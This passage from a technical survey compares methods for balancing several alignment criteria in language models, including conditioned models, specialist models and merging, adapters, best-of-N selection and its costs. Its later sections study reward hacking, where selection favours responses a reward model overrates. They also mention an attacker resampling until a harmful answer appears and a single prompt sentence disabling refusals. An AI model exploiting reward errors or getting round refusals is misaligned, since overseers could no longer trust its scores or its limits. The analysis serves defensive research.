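Spectrum Tuning, the method of Sorensen and colleagues, trains a model to adapt to the task description and examples it is given. It starts from a pretrained model and uses data from more than 40 sources, including surveys, ratings and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many examples from the same source in random order. These examples are often one person's answers to different questions. The model learns to predict only the answers.

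The model must predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over every answer that fits. With each further answer, it can narrow its predictions to that person. When the researchers trained on only the last answer in each sequence, the model did much worse at tasks with no examples, which is consistent with this explanation. They also left the description out of 20% of sequences, so that the model had to predict from examples alone.

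On new tasks, the method mostly matched the pretrained models in accuracy and gave better probabilities. Gemma's accuracy on the World Values Survey was 42.6% with Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% for the pretrained version and 40.4% for the instruction-tuned one. The probabilities differed more. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the person's actual answer, calculated from the reported losses, was 26% with Spectrum Tuning, 22% for the pretrained model and 1.7% for the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model had put nearly all its probability on its first guess, so drawing more samples from it would seldom produce the answer of a person it had misjudged.

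The researchers also drew 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. Given only a description, the Spectrum-Tuned models produced an average of 36.7 different valid outputs, compared with 5.8 for the pretrained models, whose outputs were mostly invalid, and 11.7 for the instruction-tuned ones, which kept repeating themselves. Best-of-N needs this combination of validity and variety from a base model, although Sorensen and colleagues did not test using a reward model to choose among the outputs. The Spectrum-Tuned models were weaker than the instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often missed exact instructions such as a word limit.

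### When stating a preference works better than selecting

A conditioned model has a clear advantage when the user can express the preference in words or weights and computation is scarce, because it writes only one response and needs no reward model at decoding. It can also produce responses that selection rarely returns. Suppose the response a user wants has a probability of 1% in the base model and a weighted reward 0.5 higher than every alternative. With β = 0.1, the optimal conditioned policy writes that response about 60% of the time, while best-of-4 returns it about 4% of the time.

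Selection is the better choice when people can recognise what they like but can't describe it. Someone who can't describe the right tone for a letter of condolence may still be able to pick the best of four drafts. Examples of earlier choices can replace a description, but only to a degree. In the World Values Survey test, the models saw up to about 20 of a person's earlier answers, and even the best model predicted the next answer correctly less than half of the time. Selection also adapts more easily to a new criterion, because it needs only a reward model for that criterion, whereas a model conditioned on a fixed list of weights needs more training.

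The other weakness is that a conditioned model can ignore the stated preference and give every user the same response to a prompt, which is hard to notice because that response may be fluent and sensible. A developer can check for this by sending the same prompts with opposite preferences and measuring whether the scores on each criterion change. The developer should repeat the check after every later round of fine-tuning, since even training on unrelated values or tasks might weaken the preference's effect.

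The two approaches can also be combined, with the prompt stating the preferences that the user can put into words and selection among several responses covering the rest. But ordinary training reduces the variety of the policy's responses at each weighting, so four samples for the same w may be nearly identical. A developer could avoid this by training the conditioned model for best-of-N on the criteria that the prompt leaves open, but none of the experiments with conditioned models described here tried that.

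## Comparison with one fine-tuned model per objective

A developer can also train a separate model for each criterion and send each request to the model that suits it. Such a *specialist model* gives the user the preferred kind of response in a single sample, without a reward model at decoding. Takakura and colleagues don't dispute that a specialist does well on its own criterion, but they argue that storing several large models can be impractical and that the provider may not know what the user prefers.

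### The best reward in a single draw

The optimum of KL-regularised training on one reward is the tilted distribution, which has the highest average reward of any policy at the same distance from the reference model. Responses selected by best-of-N also follow a distribution at some distance from the reference, so an ideal specialist at that distance scores at least as well on its own criterion, whichever base model the selection drew from. In the earlier example with numbers between 0 and 1, the specialists scored 1.0, while the best IAMA model scored 0.954 with four draws.

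Training can also move a model much further than best-of-N selection can. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve, a specialist with a KL divergence of D nats from that model raises the average reward by √(2D) standard deviations. At 2 nats, the gain is two standard deviations, and best-of-N on the reference model needs about 27 draws to match it. At 4.5 nats, the gain is three, and best-of-N needs more than 400 draws. These gains are in the reward model's score and may overstate the improvement in quality.

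Specialists can do very badly on criteria they weren't trained for. The Mistral-7B model trained only for helpfulness, described in the first section, scored far worse on harmlessness than the model it started from. A user who cares about both criteria needs a mixture of the two specialists, which developers can make in three main ways without training another model.

### Averaging the weights

The simplest way to combine the specialists is to average their parameters in proportion to the user's weights on the criteria, as in the Rewarded Soups baseline from the previous section. The result is a single ordinary model, which takes no more computation per response than one specialist. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which proposed this method for alignment, concluded that it efficiently yields Pareto-optimal models.

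Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, a toy network that multiplies its two parameters outputs 1 with both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but outputs 0 with their average, (0, 0). Specialists are less prone to this failure because they start from the same model and usually stay close to it. Still, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) proves that with a KL penalty, the best policy for a mixed preference may not be among the averaged models.

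Later work tries to prepare the specialist models for merging. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that models tuned separately on single objectives merge poorly because their training ignores how the objectives compete. They therefore train each model on a different mixture of the rewards before merging them. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues try to make the parameter changes for different values less dependent on one another, so that they interfere less when combined.

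### Mixing the next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues combine the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters. If every specialist has reached its optimum with the same β, each one is the tilted distribution for its own reward. Raise the probabilities of specialist i to the power wᵢ, the user's weight on criterion i, and multiply the results. Since the weights sum to one, this gives

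π₁^(w₁) · … · π_m^(w_m) ∝ π_ref · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + w_mr_m)/β )

This is exactly the model that training on the weighted sum of rewards is meant to produce, but obtaining it requires neither that training nor access to the rewards.

In the earlier example of three responses, A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores the reverse, and C scores 0.6 on both. If the reference model produces them equally often and β is 0.1, the helpfulness specialist produces A 98% of the time, the harmlessness specialist produces B 98% of the time, and each produces C 2% of the time. Picking one of the two specialists at random would also produce C only 2% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights raises C to 58%, because C is the only response to which both specialists assign more than a negligible probability.

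However, there are too many possible responses to multiply the probabilities for each one, so Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, chooses the token with the highest weighted product at each step. This can go wrong when the specialists agree on an opening for different reasons. Suppose that A and B begin with the same word and C with another. If both specialists give the shared first word a probability of 98%, the method chooses it. It can then no longer produce C, so the user gets A or B.

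Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, mixing the models' probabilities gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging their parameters. Mixing probabilities also did better for every pair of criteria. For harmlessness and humour, a model trained for the exact mixture did better still, but it works only for that mixture.

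Averaging the specialists' weights requires them to have the same architecture and starting point, while mixing their probabilities requires only the same tokenizer. Shi and colleagues mixed the probabilities of 13-billion-parameter models with those of a 7-billion-parameter one, and their best mixture reduced toxic output on one benchmark to nearly zero. However, every specialist has to process every token, so a mixture of ten takes ten times the computation of a single model.

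### Adding weight differences

The third way treats what a specialist has learned as a difference between two sets of parameters. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, subtract the parameters before training from those after it, and call the result an *alignment vector*. A developer adds it back with a chosen strength λ, which gives the new parameters θ:

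θ = θ_base + λ · (θ_specialist − θ_base)

With several specialists, the developer adds one such term for each. If the strengths sum to one, this is the same as averaging the specialists' parameters. But they don't have to sum to one, and a negative strength pushes the model away from what that specialist learned.

Shahriar and colleagues trained separate specialist versions of Mistral 7B Instruct for medical, financial and legal questions. They trained each to prefer expert answers over general ones, and general answers over declining to answer. For each test question, they then checked which of three prepared answers the steered model assigned the highest probability. The table gives the results for medical questions.

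| How the model was steered | Expert | General | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Prompt asking it not to answer | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Vector with λ = 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Vector with λ = −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Vector with λ = −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% |

A single specialist trained towards expert answers could therefore also produce the opposite behaviour, and far more reliably than a prompt could. The middle setting (λ = −0.7) was much less precise, with general answers the most common but less than half of the total.

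With three levels in each of three domains, there are 27 combinations. Training a model for each would take 27 runs, while training the vectors takes three. Shahriar and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 12 times. Someone still has to find the right strengths for each combination by trial and error. The vectors are also not independent. The researchers note that a vector trained on expert medical answers carries a general tendency towards expertise, which can affect the legal and financial answers.

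### Adapters and the storage argument

Takakura and colleagues argue that storing a model for each criterion can be impractical for large models. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so ten fine-tuned models would take up about 140 gigabytes if each is stored as a full copy.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids the copies. It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ of a layer and trains only a small correction:

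W = W₀ + B · A

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Alpaca 7B, which Takakura and colleagues used, has 32 layers, so correcting two attention matrices in each layer takes 4.2 million parameters, or about 8 megabytes. Ten specialists would add 84 megabytes to the 14 gigabytes of the shared model. Even an adapter with a rank of 64 on every matrix in every layer would have about 160 million parameters and take up 320 megabytes.

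A server can keep one copy of W₀ in memory and apply a different correction to each request. Multiplying by B and A adds little computation, about 0.4% of the operations needed to multiply by W₀. A set of five specialists for the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B has 33.1 million adapter parameters in total, less than 0.4% of the model's size (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*).

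IAMA also needs extra storage, because best-of-N requires a reward model for each criterion at decoding. A service that used Takakura and colleagues' two 4-billion-parameter reward models to select responses would store 15 billion parameters in total, slightly more than two full 7-billion-parameter specialists and about twice as many as one model with two adapters. Smaller reward models, or reward models that are themselves adapters, would reduce this total.

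The storage argument therefore applies only to specialists that need full fine-tuning. Karouzos and Aletras used adapters for every method they compared, so their results don't show how much quality, if any, a specialist loses when it is trained with an adapter instead of full fine-tuning.

### Training the adapters together

Separately trained specialists never learn to work in combination. LambdaMix, the method that Karouzos and Aletras propose, also has one adapter per criterion, but trains them together in a single run:

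1. Choose weights λ₁ to λ_m for the criteria, starting from an even balance and moving to more lopsided ones as training goes on.
2. Set each layer to W₀ plus the weighted sum of the corrections, λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λ_mB_mA_m, multiplied by a fixed constant.
3. Generate eight responses per prompt with this mixture and score each on every criterion.
4. Put the scores on a common scale within each group of eight, then combine them using the same weights.
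5. Update the adapters with GRPO.

At decoding, LambdaMix uses the user's weights to set the mixture and generates a single response. It is a preference-conditioned model built from the same parts as a set of models fine-tuned for one objective each.

The table compares it with specialists on two tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B. The first task is to answer potentially harmful requests helpfully but safely, and the second is to solve school mathematics problems while following rules about format, length or wording. The last two columns give the *hypervolume*, the area covered by all pairs of scores that at least one of a method's settings matches or beats. A larger area means a better front.

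| Method | Training runs | Adapter parameters | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Mathematics with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 0 | 0.685 | 0.466 |
| Five GRPO models, one per weighting | 5 | 33.1 million | 0.740 | 0.695 |
| Two specialists, averaged weights | 2 | 13.2 million | 0.743 | 0.685 |
| Two specialists, added weight differences | 2 | 13.2 million | 0.760 | 0.692 |
| Two specialists and their merger, with a trained router | 3 | 19.9 million | 0.760 | 0.686 |
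| Weights written in the prompt | 1 | 6.6 million | 0.776 | 0.522 |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 13.2 million | 0.874 | 0.810 |

Two of the five GRPO models were each trained purely for one criterion, and the other three were trained for mixtures. These models have a slight disadvantage in this comparison because more settings can cover more area, and they offer only five, while most of the other methods had eleven and the added weight differences had 25.

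On helpfulness and harmlessness, one LambdaMix setting beat every other method's best score on each criterion. This large lead doesn't show that specialists are inherently worse. An ideal specialist would score at least as high on its own criterion as any other model at the same distance from the starting model, so these specialists were probably still far from their optimum after 500 updates.

Another experiment by Karouzos and Aletras supports this reading. They trained LambdaMix's two adapters with the preference weights fixed at equal values. The resulting model had a hypervolume of 0.820, enough to account for about 60% of LambdaMix's lead over the five GRPO models. Most of the lead therefore comes from how the adapters are built or initialised, or from some other difference in the training, rather than from training on many preferences. Training on many preferences did make the model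 steerable, since LambdaMix's average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across the weightings, compared with 0.12 for the fixed-weight version.

Specialists did better in other comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the router beat LambdaMix on both tasks, scoring 0.784 against 0.763 on one and 0.558 against 0.529 on the other. On a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording, the GRPO models scored 0.426 with Qwen3.5-9B and standard LambdaMix scored 0.386. LambdaMix beat the GRPO models there only without the step that puts the scores on a common scale.

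With each of these methods, the model generated one response per prompt, and none of the models was trained for best-of-N. The results show that a developer can get a range of trade-offs from one training run while sampling only one response per prompt, as an alternative to both IAMA and specialist models.

### Small value models instead of specialists

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a small value model for each criterion, to use in the token-by-token guidance described in the first section. The user's preference sets the weight of each value model. MAVIS (August 2025) takes this approach and reports better trade-offs than combining specialists after training.

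Value models take less computation to train than specialists if they are much smaller than the main model. But *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports two problems with using a separate value model for each criterion. Loading and running them all takes a lot of memory and computation as the number of criteria grows, and adding up their predictions gave relatively poor control over the balance between criteria. The paper therefore merges the value models' parameters into one model, which applies weight averaging to the value models instead of the specialists.

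The value model's design also affects speed. A value model with a single output has to run once for every candidate token. *Merge and Guide* uses one with many outputs, which estimates the value of all candidates in one pass. If such a value model has 1 billion parameters and the main model has 7 billion, each criterion adds about 14% to the computation for a response. Two criteria would add about 29%, far less than generating the three extra responses that best-of-4 requires.

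### When the provider does not know the preference

Takakura and colleagues also argue that a provider who doesn't know the user's preference can't choose the right specialist. IAMA still works in that case if the system shows several responses and the user picks one.

This is an advantage over a service that sends each request to a single specialist. If half the users want response A and half want B, a provider that doesn't know which users want which picks the wrong specialist half the time. With four draws from an IAMA model that produces A and B equally often, only 6% of users see no suitable answer, and selecting an answer requires no reward model.

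But a provider with specialists can also show several responses, one from each. With two specialists, the user always sees both kinds of response, with two draws instead of four. With ten specialists and room for only four responses, choosing four specialists at random includes the right one 40% of the time. This is slightly better than the 34% calculated earlier for four draws from an evenly split IAMA model, because those draws can repeat a kind.

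IAMA's main advantage may be on prompts where the criteria don't conflict. For a question about cooking pasta, the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists might give nearly the same answer, so showing both wastes a draw. An IAMA model can learn how much its responses to each prompt need to differ, and in which direction. It can also offer compromises that no specialist would write. The published experiments don't measure either effect, and they don't have users choose for themselves.

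### The cost of training and serving

Specialists need more training, while IAMA needs more computation for every request. Which costs less in total depends on how many requests the model serves. Suppose that F_S is the cost of training one specialist, F_I the cost of training the IAMA model, N the number of draws, and s the cost of scoring a response relative to generating it. For m criteria and Q requests, the totals are

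specialists: m · F_S + Q

IAMA: F_I + Q · N · (1 + s)

with the cost of generating one response as the unit. The two totals are equal when

Q = ( m · F_S − F_I ) / ( N · (1 + s) − 1 )

The settings of Takakura and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, which ran for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 48, allow a rough estimate of compute. If the batch size counts responses, as in the TRL library they used, one run generates 48,000 responses. Training on each response takes about five units: one to generate it, three to update the model (one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass), and one to run the reference model for the KL penalty. Each score from a 4-billion-parameter reward model adds about 0.57 units when the main model has 7 billion parameters. A specialist needs one score per training response, and IAMA needs m. At decoding, best-of-4 for one criterion takes about 6.3 units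 (4 × 1.57).

The table gives the totals in millions of units, assuming that each specialist gets as many training responses as the IAMA model and that prompts are short.

| Requests served | Two specialists | IAMA, two criteria | Ten specialists | IAMA, ten criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 2.68 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 2.77 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.53 | 6.58 | 3.67 | 6.80 |

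With two criteria, specialists become cheaper after about 45,000 requests. Each further criterion raises the threshold by about 45,000, so with ten criteria it is about 409,000. A popular service would pass either number quickly. IAMA is cheaper when a model has few users and many criteria, or when a developer expects to retrain so often that no version serves many requests.

Long prompts narrow the gap, because the software can process a prompt once and reuse the result for all four responses. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens and responses of 200, one draw requires processing 4,200 tokens and four draws require 4,800. If the reward model can also reuse the prompt, best-of-4 takes about 1.8 times as much compute as a single draw, instead of 6.3 times.

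These totals assume that one draw from a specialist is as good as the best of four from an IAMA model. No published test compares IAMA with specialists directly, so the difference in quality is unknown. A fair test would train both from the same starting model to the same KL divergence, use adapters for the specialists, and compare them both at equal computation per request and at equal numbers of draws.

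### Sharing draws between criteria

A system can choose the most helpful, the most harmless and the shortest answer from the same four responses from an IAMA model, whereas a set of specialist models has to generate a separate response for each criterion.

However, scoring can use more compute than sharing saves. With the 4-billion-parameter reward models, each additional criterion requires four more scores, which use 2.3 units of compute, while one more response from a specialist uses 1. Sharing reduces total compute only if a score uses less than 1/N as much as a response. With four draws from a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward model must therefore have fewer than 1.75 billion parameters.

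With a single reward model that scores all criteria in one pass, generating and scoring the four candidates takes 6.3 units regardless of the number of criteria. IAMA therefore takes fewer units than the specialists when the system needs the best answer for seven or more criteria. If users choose for themselves, no scoring is needed and the four draws take 4 units, which is less than generating one answer from every specialist when there are more than four specialists.

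## Faulty reward models and criteria that must not be traded away

The comparisons so far have mostly treated a reward model's score as the quality of a response, but no reward model is that accurate. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring responses, including ones that the reward model overrates.

Suppose that 99% of a model's responses vary evenly in true quality from 0 to 1, and that the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true quality of 0, but some quirk earns them the top score. If the user receives the highest-scoring of N responses, its average quality is 0.99^N · N/(N+1). This rises from 0.50 for one response to 0.77 for four and 0.82 for ten, then falls to 0.52 for 64 and 0.36 for 100, because a larger set is more likely to contain a worthless response with the top score. The average score of the selected response keeps rising as N grows.

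*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy trained on it apologised persistently until the training run collapsed.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues, who proved that a large N can lower true quality, also worked out how large the loss can be. They define the reward model's error ε as the root-mean-square gap between its scores and the true rewards, over responses from the base model. To compare the base model with a better policy π*, they use the coverage coefficient

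C = E[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ], with y drawn from π*

which is small when the base model often writes what π* would write.

Selection can magnify errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any policy is at most √C · ε, where C is now that policy's own coefficient. For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N−1), or roughly N/2. If ε is 0.1, the score of the returned response can be wrong by up to 0.15 on average with four draws, 0.29 with 16 and 0.71 with 100.

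For rewards between 0 and 1, the main theorem of Huang and colleagues limits how far best-of-N falls short of π*. Once N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε)/N + √N · ε

Drawing more responses shrinks the first term, because a good response becomes more likely, but increases the second, because more of the reward model's errors are exposed. Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for any sampling method is proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to a tenth would lower that limit tenfold, but would lower the best-of-N upper bound on the shortfall only about 4.6-fold.

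Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower limit up to a constant factor. It aims to sample from

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/β )

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is whatever cut-off makes the probabilities sum to one. The procedure estimates λ from N draws, then accepts or rejects responses at random in proportion to these weights. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.125, λ is 0.5. The lower half of the responses disappears and the very best become four times as likely, as under best-of-4. Drawing 1,000 responses only approximates this distribution better. Under best-of-1,000, the top responses would become 1,000 times as likely.

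The researchers tested both methods on problems with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy with a budget of 8,192 draws, compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
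| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Best-of-N clearly hurt results only with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, and choosing a better reward model mattered more than choosing a pessimistic selection rule. Many of the differences between the two rules are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192.

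### Why a later analysis finds best-of-N optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favourably because they define success differently. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, so the numerical "true reward" may not mean much beyond the ranking it implies. ε also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-N's choice.

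| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
| Reward model's error | Squared gap between scores | Share of response pairs ranked wrongly |
| Distance from π* to the base model | Average probability ratio | Probability of π* in excess of M times the base model's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
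| Cautious alternative | Weights that rise above a cut-off | Random choice among the top 1/M of responses |

If e is the share of misranked pairs, their first theorem limits the shortfall in win rate to a constant times

N · e · log(1/e) + E_M, where M = N/log(1/e)

and E_M is the excess probability in the third row of the table. A matching lower bound shows that no other method of sampling and scoring can do much better in the worst case. A large N still does harm, since the first term grows with it. Their remedy is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M. With M = 4, that means any response from the top quarter, however many the system draws. They also prove that the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse than this on win rate. The paper contains no experiments.

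The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare responses whose true rewards are far from their scores. These responses can change an average a lot but hardly affect a win rate, which counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally. Win rate is therefore a reasonable goal for tone or style, but a poor one for harmlessness, where the size of a failure matters. The guarantee is also weak for ordinary reward models. If a reward model misranks 22% of pairs, which is close to how often the judge in the InfAlign experiments disagreed with people, the first term is already 1.3 at N = 4, ignoring the constant, even though win rates can't differ by more than 1.

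### Finding the point where selection starts to hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Their main theorem is that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, so it always rises, always falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

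The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses that the reward model ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward after best-of-N is then 1 − 0.5^N + 0.9^N − 0.999^N, which rises to 0.61 at three draws, falls to 0.05 at 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at 1,000. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds if the true reward has a single peak when plotted against the reward model's ranking.

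In one of the paper's examples, the best responses are at the 92nd percentile of the ranking and worthless ones are at the very top. Its formula gives an average true reward of 0.19 with one draw, a peak of 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws, and 0.19 again with 156.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the peak from a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards. A developer needs that sample only once and could get the true rewards from a stronger but slower judge. HedgeTune can tune N, the temperature of soft best-of-N, or Best-of-Poisson, the variant with a random number of draws for which IAMA can also train a model. When rewards are evenly spread, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of what exact tilting needs for the same average reward.

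In a controlled test, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the reward model's ranking misleading at the top. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more draws. In a second test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then selected from 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. In others, the small reward model was misleading from the start, and not selecting at all worked best.

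The right amount of caution also depends on how often extreme scores occur. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that greedy selection is fairly safe when scores have light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare. With heavy tails, best-of-N is more likely to pick a response whose extreme score is badly wrong. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the method estimates the shape of the tail and uses it to choose a rule between optimistic and pessimistic selection.

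### When the same reward model trains and selects

All of these analyses assume a fixed base model, but training in IAMA changes it, possibly using the same reward models that later choose among the responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the base model's probability of producing a rare exploit and the number of draws limit how often best-of-N can find it. Training against the reward model raises that probability. Under the limit of 0.1 nats per response considered earlier, training could increase how often best-of-4 returns an overrated kind of response from 4% to 28%.

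Better coverage doesn't necessarily make up for this. Suppose training raises the share of good responses from 1% to 10%, which lowers C from 100 to 10. If the share of worthless responses with top scores also rises from 1% to 10%, ε² rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The product C · ε², which determines the best possible guarantee, stays the same.

Training for best-of-N may add to the risk. Non-linear GRPO multiplies reward differences near the top, where overrated responses are most common, by up to N. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes best-of-N training as encouraging heavy tails, because it favours rare high-scoring responses over a good average. If the trained model's scores do become heavy-tailed, *Best-of-Tails* implies that greedy selection is the wrong rule.

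Nobody appears to have measured the combined effect, and Huang and colleagues leave the joint design of training and selection to future work. The closest result is from Bagirov and colleagues, who found a decline at large N after standard training. But their rewards came from running programs on tests, so the likely cause was lost variety rather than a faulty reward model.

One could test this directly by training one policy against reward model A and another against reward model B, using each reward model in turn to select the best of N samples from each policy, and having people judge the selected samples as N grows. If the errors compound, quality should peak at a smaller N when the same reward model is used for both training and selection. Until someone runs such a test, it seems prudent to select with a reward model trained on different data from the one used to train the policy.

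### Responses kept for someone else's criterion

A second problem is that, even with perfect reward models, a model that serves conflicting criteria has to keep writing some responses that are bad on each criterion. *Compute Aligned Training* notes that best-of-N training doesn't penalise a model for N − 1 failures if the remaining response succeeds. Anyone who selects responses differently can still get those failures.

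In the worked example with responses between 0 and 1, the first criterion's reward is 1 − y², and the best model for two draws spreads its responses evenly. Someone who picks the worse of two draws gets the larger y. Its density is 2y, so the average of y² is

∫ 2y · y² dy = 1/2, integrated from 0 to 1

and the average reward is 0.50. A model that always outputs 0.5 would still give this person 0.75. The table extends the calculation to the other cases.

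| Model | Best of two | One draw | Worst of two | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| IAMA optimum for N = 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| IAMA optimum for N = 4 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The last two columns hardly matter when the criterion is answer length, because nobody has much reason to look for the answer they like least. For harmlessness, these columns describe an attacker who keeps asking until the model produces something dangerous.

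### Minimums, worst-of-N terms and hard constraints

Replacing the weighted sum with a minimum doesn't solve this. IAMA takes the minimum only after selecting separately for each criterion, so the evenly spread model still scores 0.83 on both. The minimum would have to apply to each response, but then the best response is y = 0.5, with a minimum of 0.75, and the model goes back to the compromise. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies, at decoding, a maximin objective, which raises the lowest reward. Such an objective suits a system whose single response must be acceptable on every criterion, but it removes most of the reason for keeping the model diverse.

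A worst-of-N term for harmlessness is more selective. InfAlign trained for worst-of-N alone, but a developer could add it to the IAMA objective for one criterion only. Let the second criterion in the example stand for harmlessness, with reward 1 − (1 − y)², and add its worst-of-two reward with the same weight as the other two terms. The best and the worst of two draws always add up to twice the single-draw average, so the harmlessness part of the objective becomes ordinary single-draw training. Solving for the best distribution as before gives

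C*(y) = 2 − 1/y for y above 0.5, and 0 below

The model never writes a response below 0.5, so every response scores at least 0.75 for harmlessness. The worst of two draws rises from 0.50 to 0.84 on that criterion, but the best of two falls from 0.83 to 0.61 on the first criterion. A heavier weight on the worst-of-two term would make the objective partly convex, and the convergence proof for non-linear GRPO would no longer apply.

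Constraints go further, because they set a limit that gains on other criteria cannot offset. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) divides the criteria into those that training optimises with the user's weights and those it enforces as constraints. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) instead ranks the criteria during training, for instance with safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as secondary. A limit on average harm, as in Safe RLHF, still permits a few very harmful responses if the others are mild enough. A limit on the share of responses below a safety threshold would address that directly.

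A system can also apply constraints during decoding. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes removing options that violate a constraint before comparing the rest on the other criteria. If no option passes, or the system can't tell which constraints apply, a non-answer is the right output and should count as one of the options.

The filter is also an imperfect model, and selection magnifies its mistakes too. Suppose that 20% of the responses to a prompt are harmful and the filter misses 5% of those. About 1% of all sampled responses are then harmful but pass the filter. If these also score highest for helpfulness, best-of-4 returns one about 4% of the time and best-of-16 about 15% of the time. Increasing N to get more helpful answers therefore also makes a harmful answer more likely, even though the filter hasn't changed.

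### The case for control at inference

The ICML 2026 position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* bases its argument on the distinction between objectives that people may trade off and constraints that should stay non-negotiable. Multi-objective reinforcement learning already deals with trade-offs, and safe reinforcement learning deals with constraints and the policies that satisfy them. The paper argues that control has to move from training to deployment because retraining a large model for every configuration of preferences is infeasible. It proposes that training should produce reusable representations of the objectives and of safety, which the system should combine at inference time.

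IAMA fits the first half of this programme but not the second, because its objective weights harmlessness like any other criterion. A large enough gain in helpfulness can therefore outweigh a loss in harmlessness.

The argument from the cost of retraining is weaker than it looks, since small adapters make specialist models inexpensive to store and a single run can train a model that takes preference weights as input. Both methods still let a deployer choose the balance after training, so this objection affects which method to use more than whether the balance should be adjustable. A more serious objection is that someone may badly adjust any setting a deployer can change. In the MetaAlign experiments, one sentence in the prompt was enough to turn refusals off. Non-negotiable constraints therefore need some protection from the controls that set preferences.

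People also disagree about which criteria should be fixed and which should be adjustable. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) treats safety requirements as diverse and adapts the model to them at inference, instead of training a single set of principles into the model. A limit that one provider treats as fixed may be adjustable for another, such as a publisher of violent fiction. Combining the remaining preferences is not neutral either. *Position* (2026), which argues that general alignment has hit a ceiling, warns that aggregation can erase minority views and says the right response is sometimes to clarify or negotiate. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that some researchers reject aggregation altogether as a way to reconcile plural values.

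### Who sets the criteria for open weights

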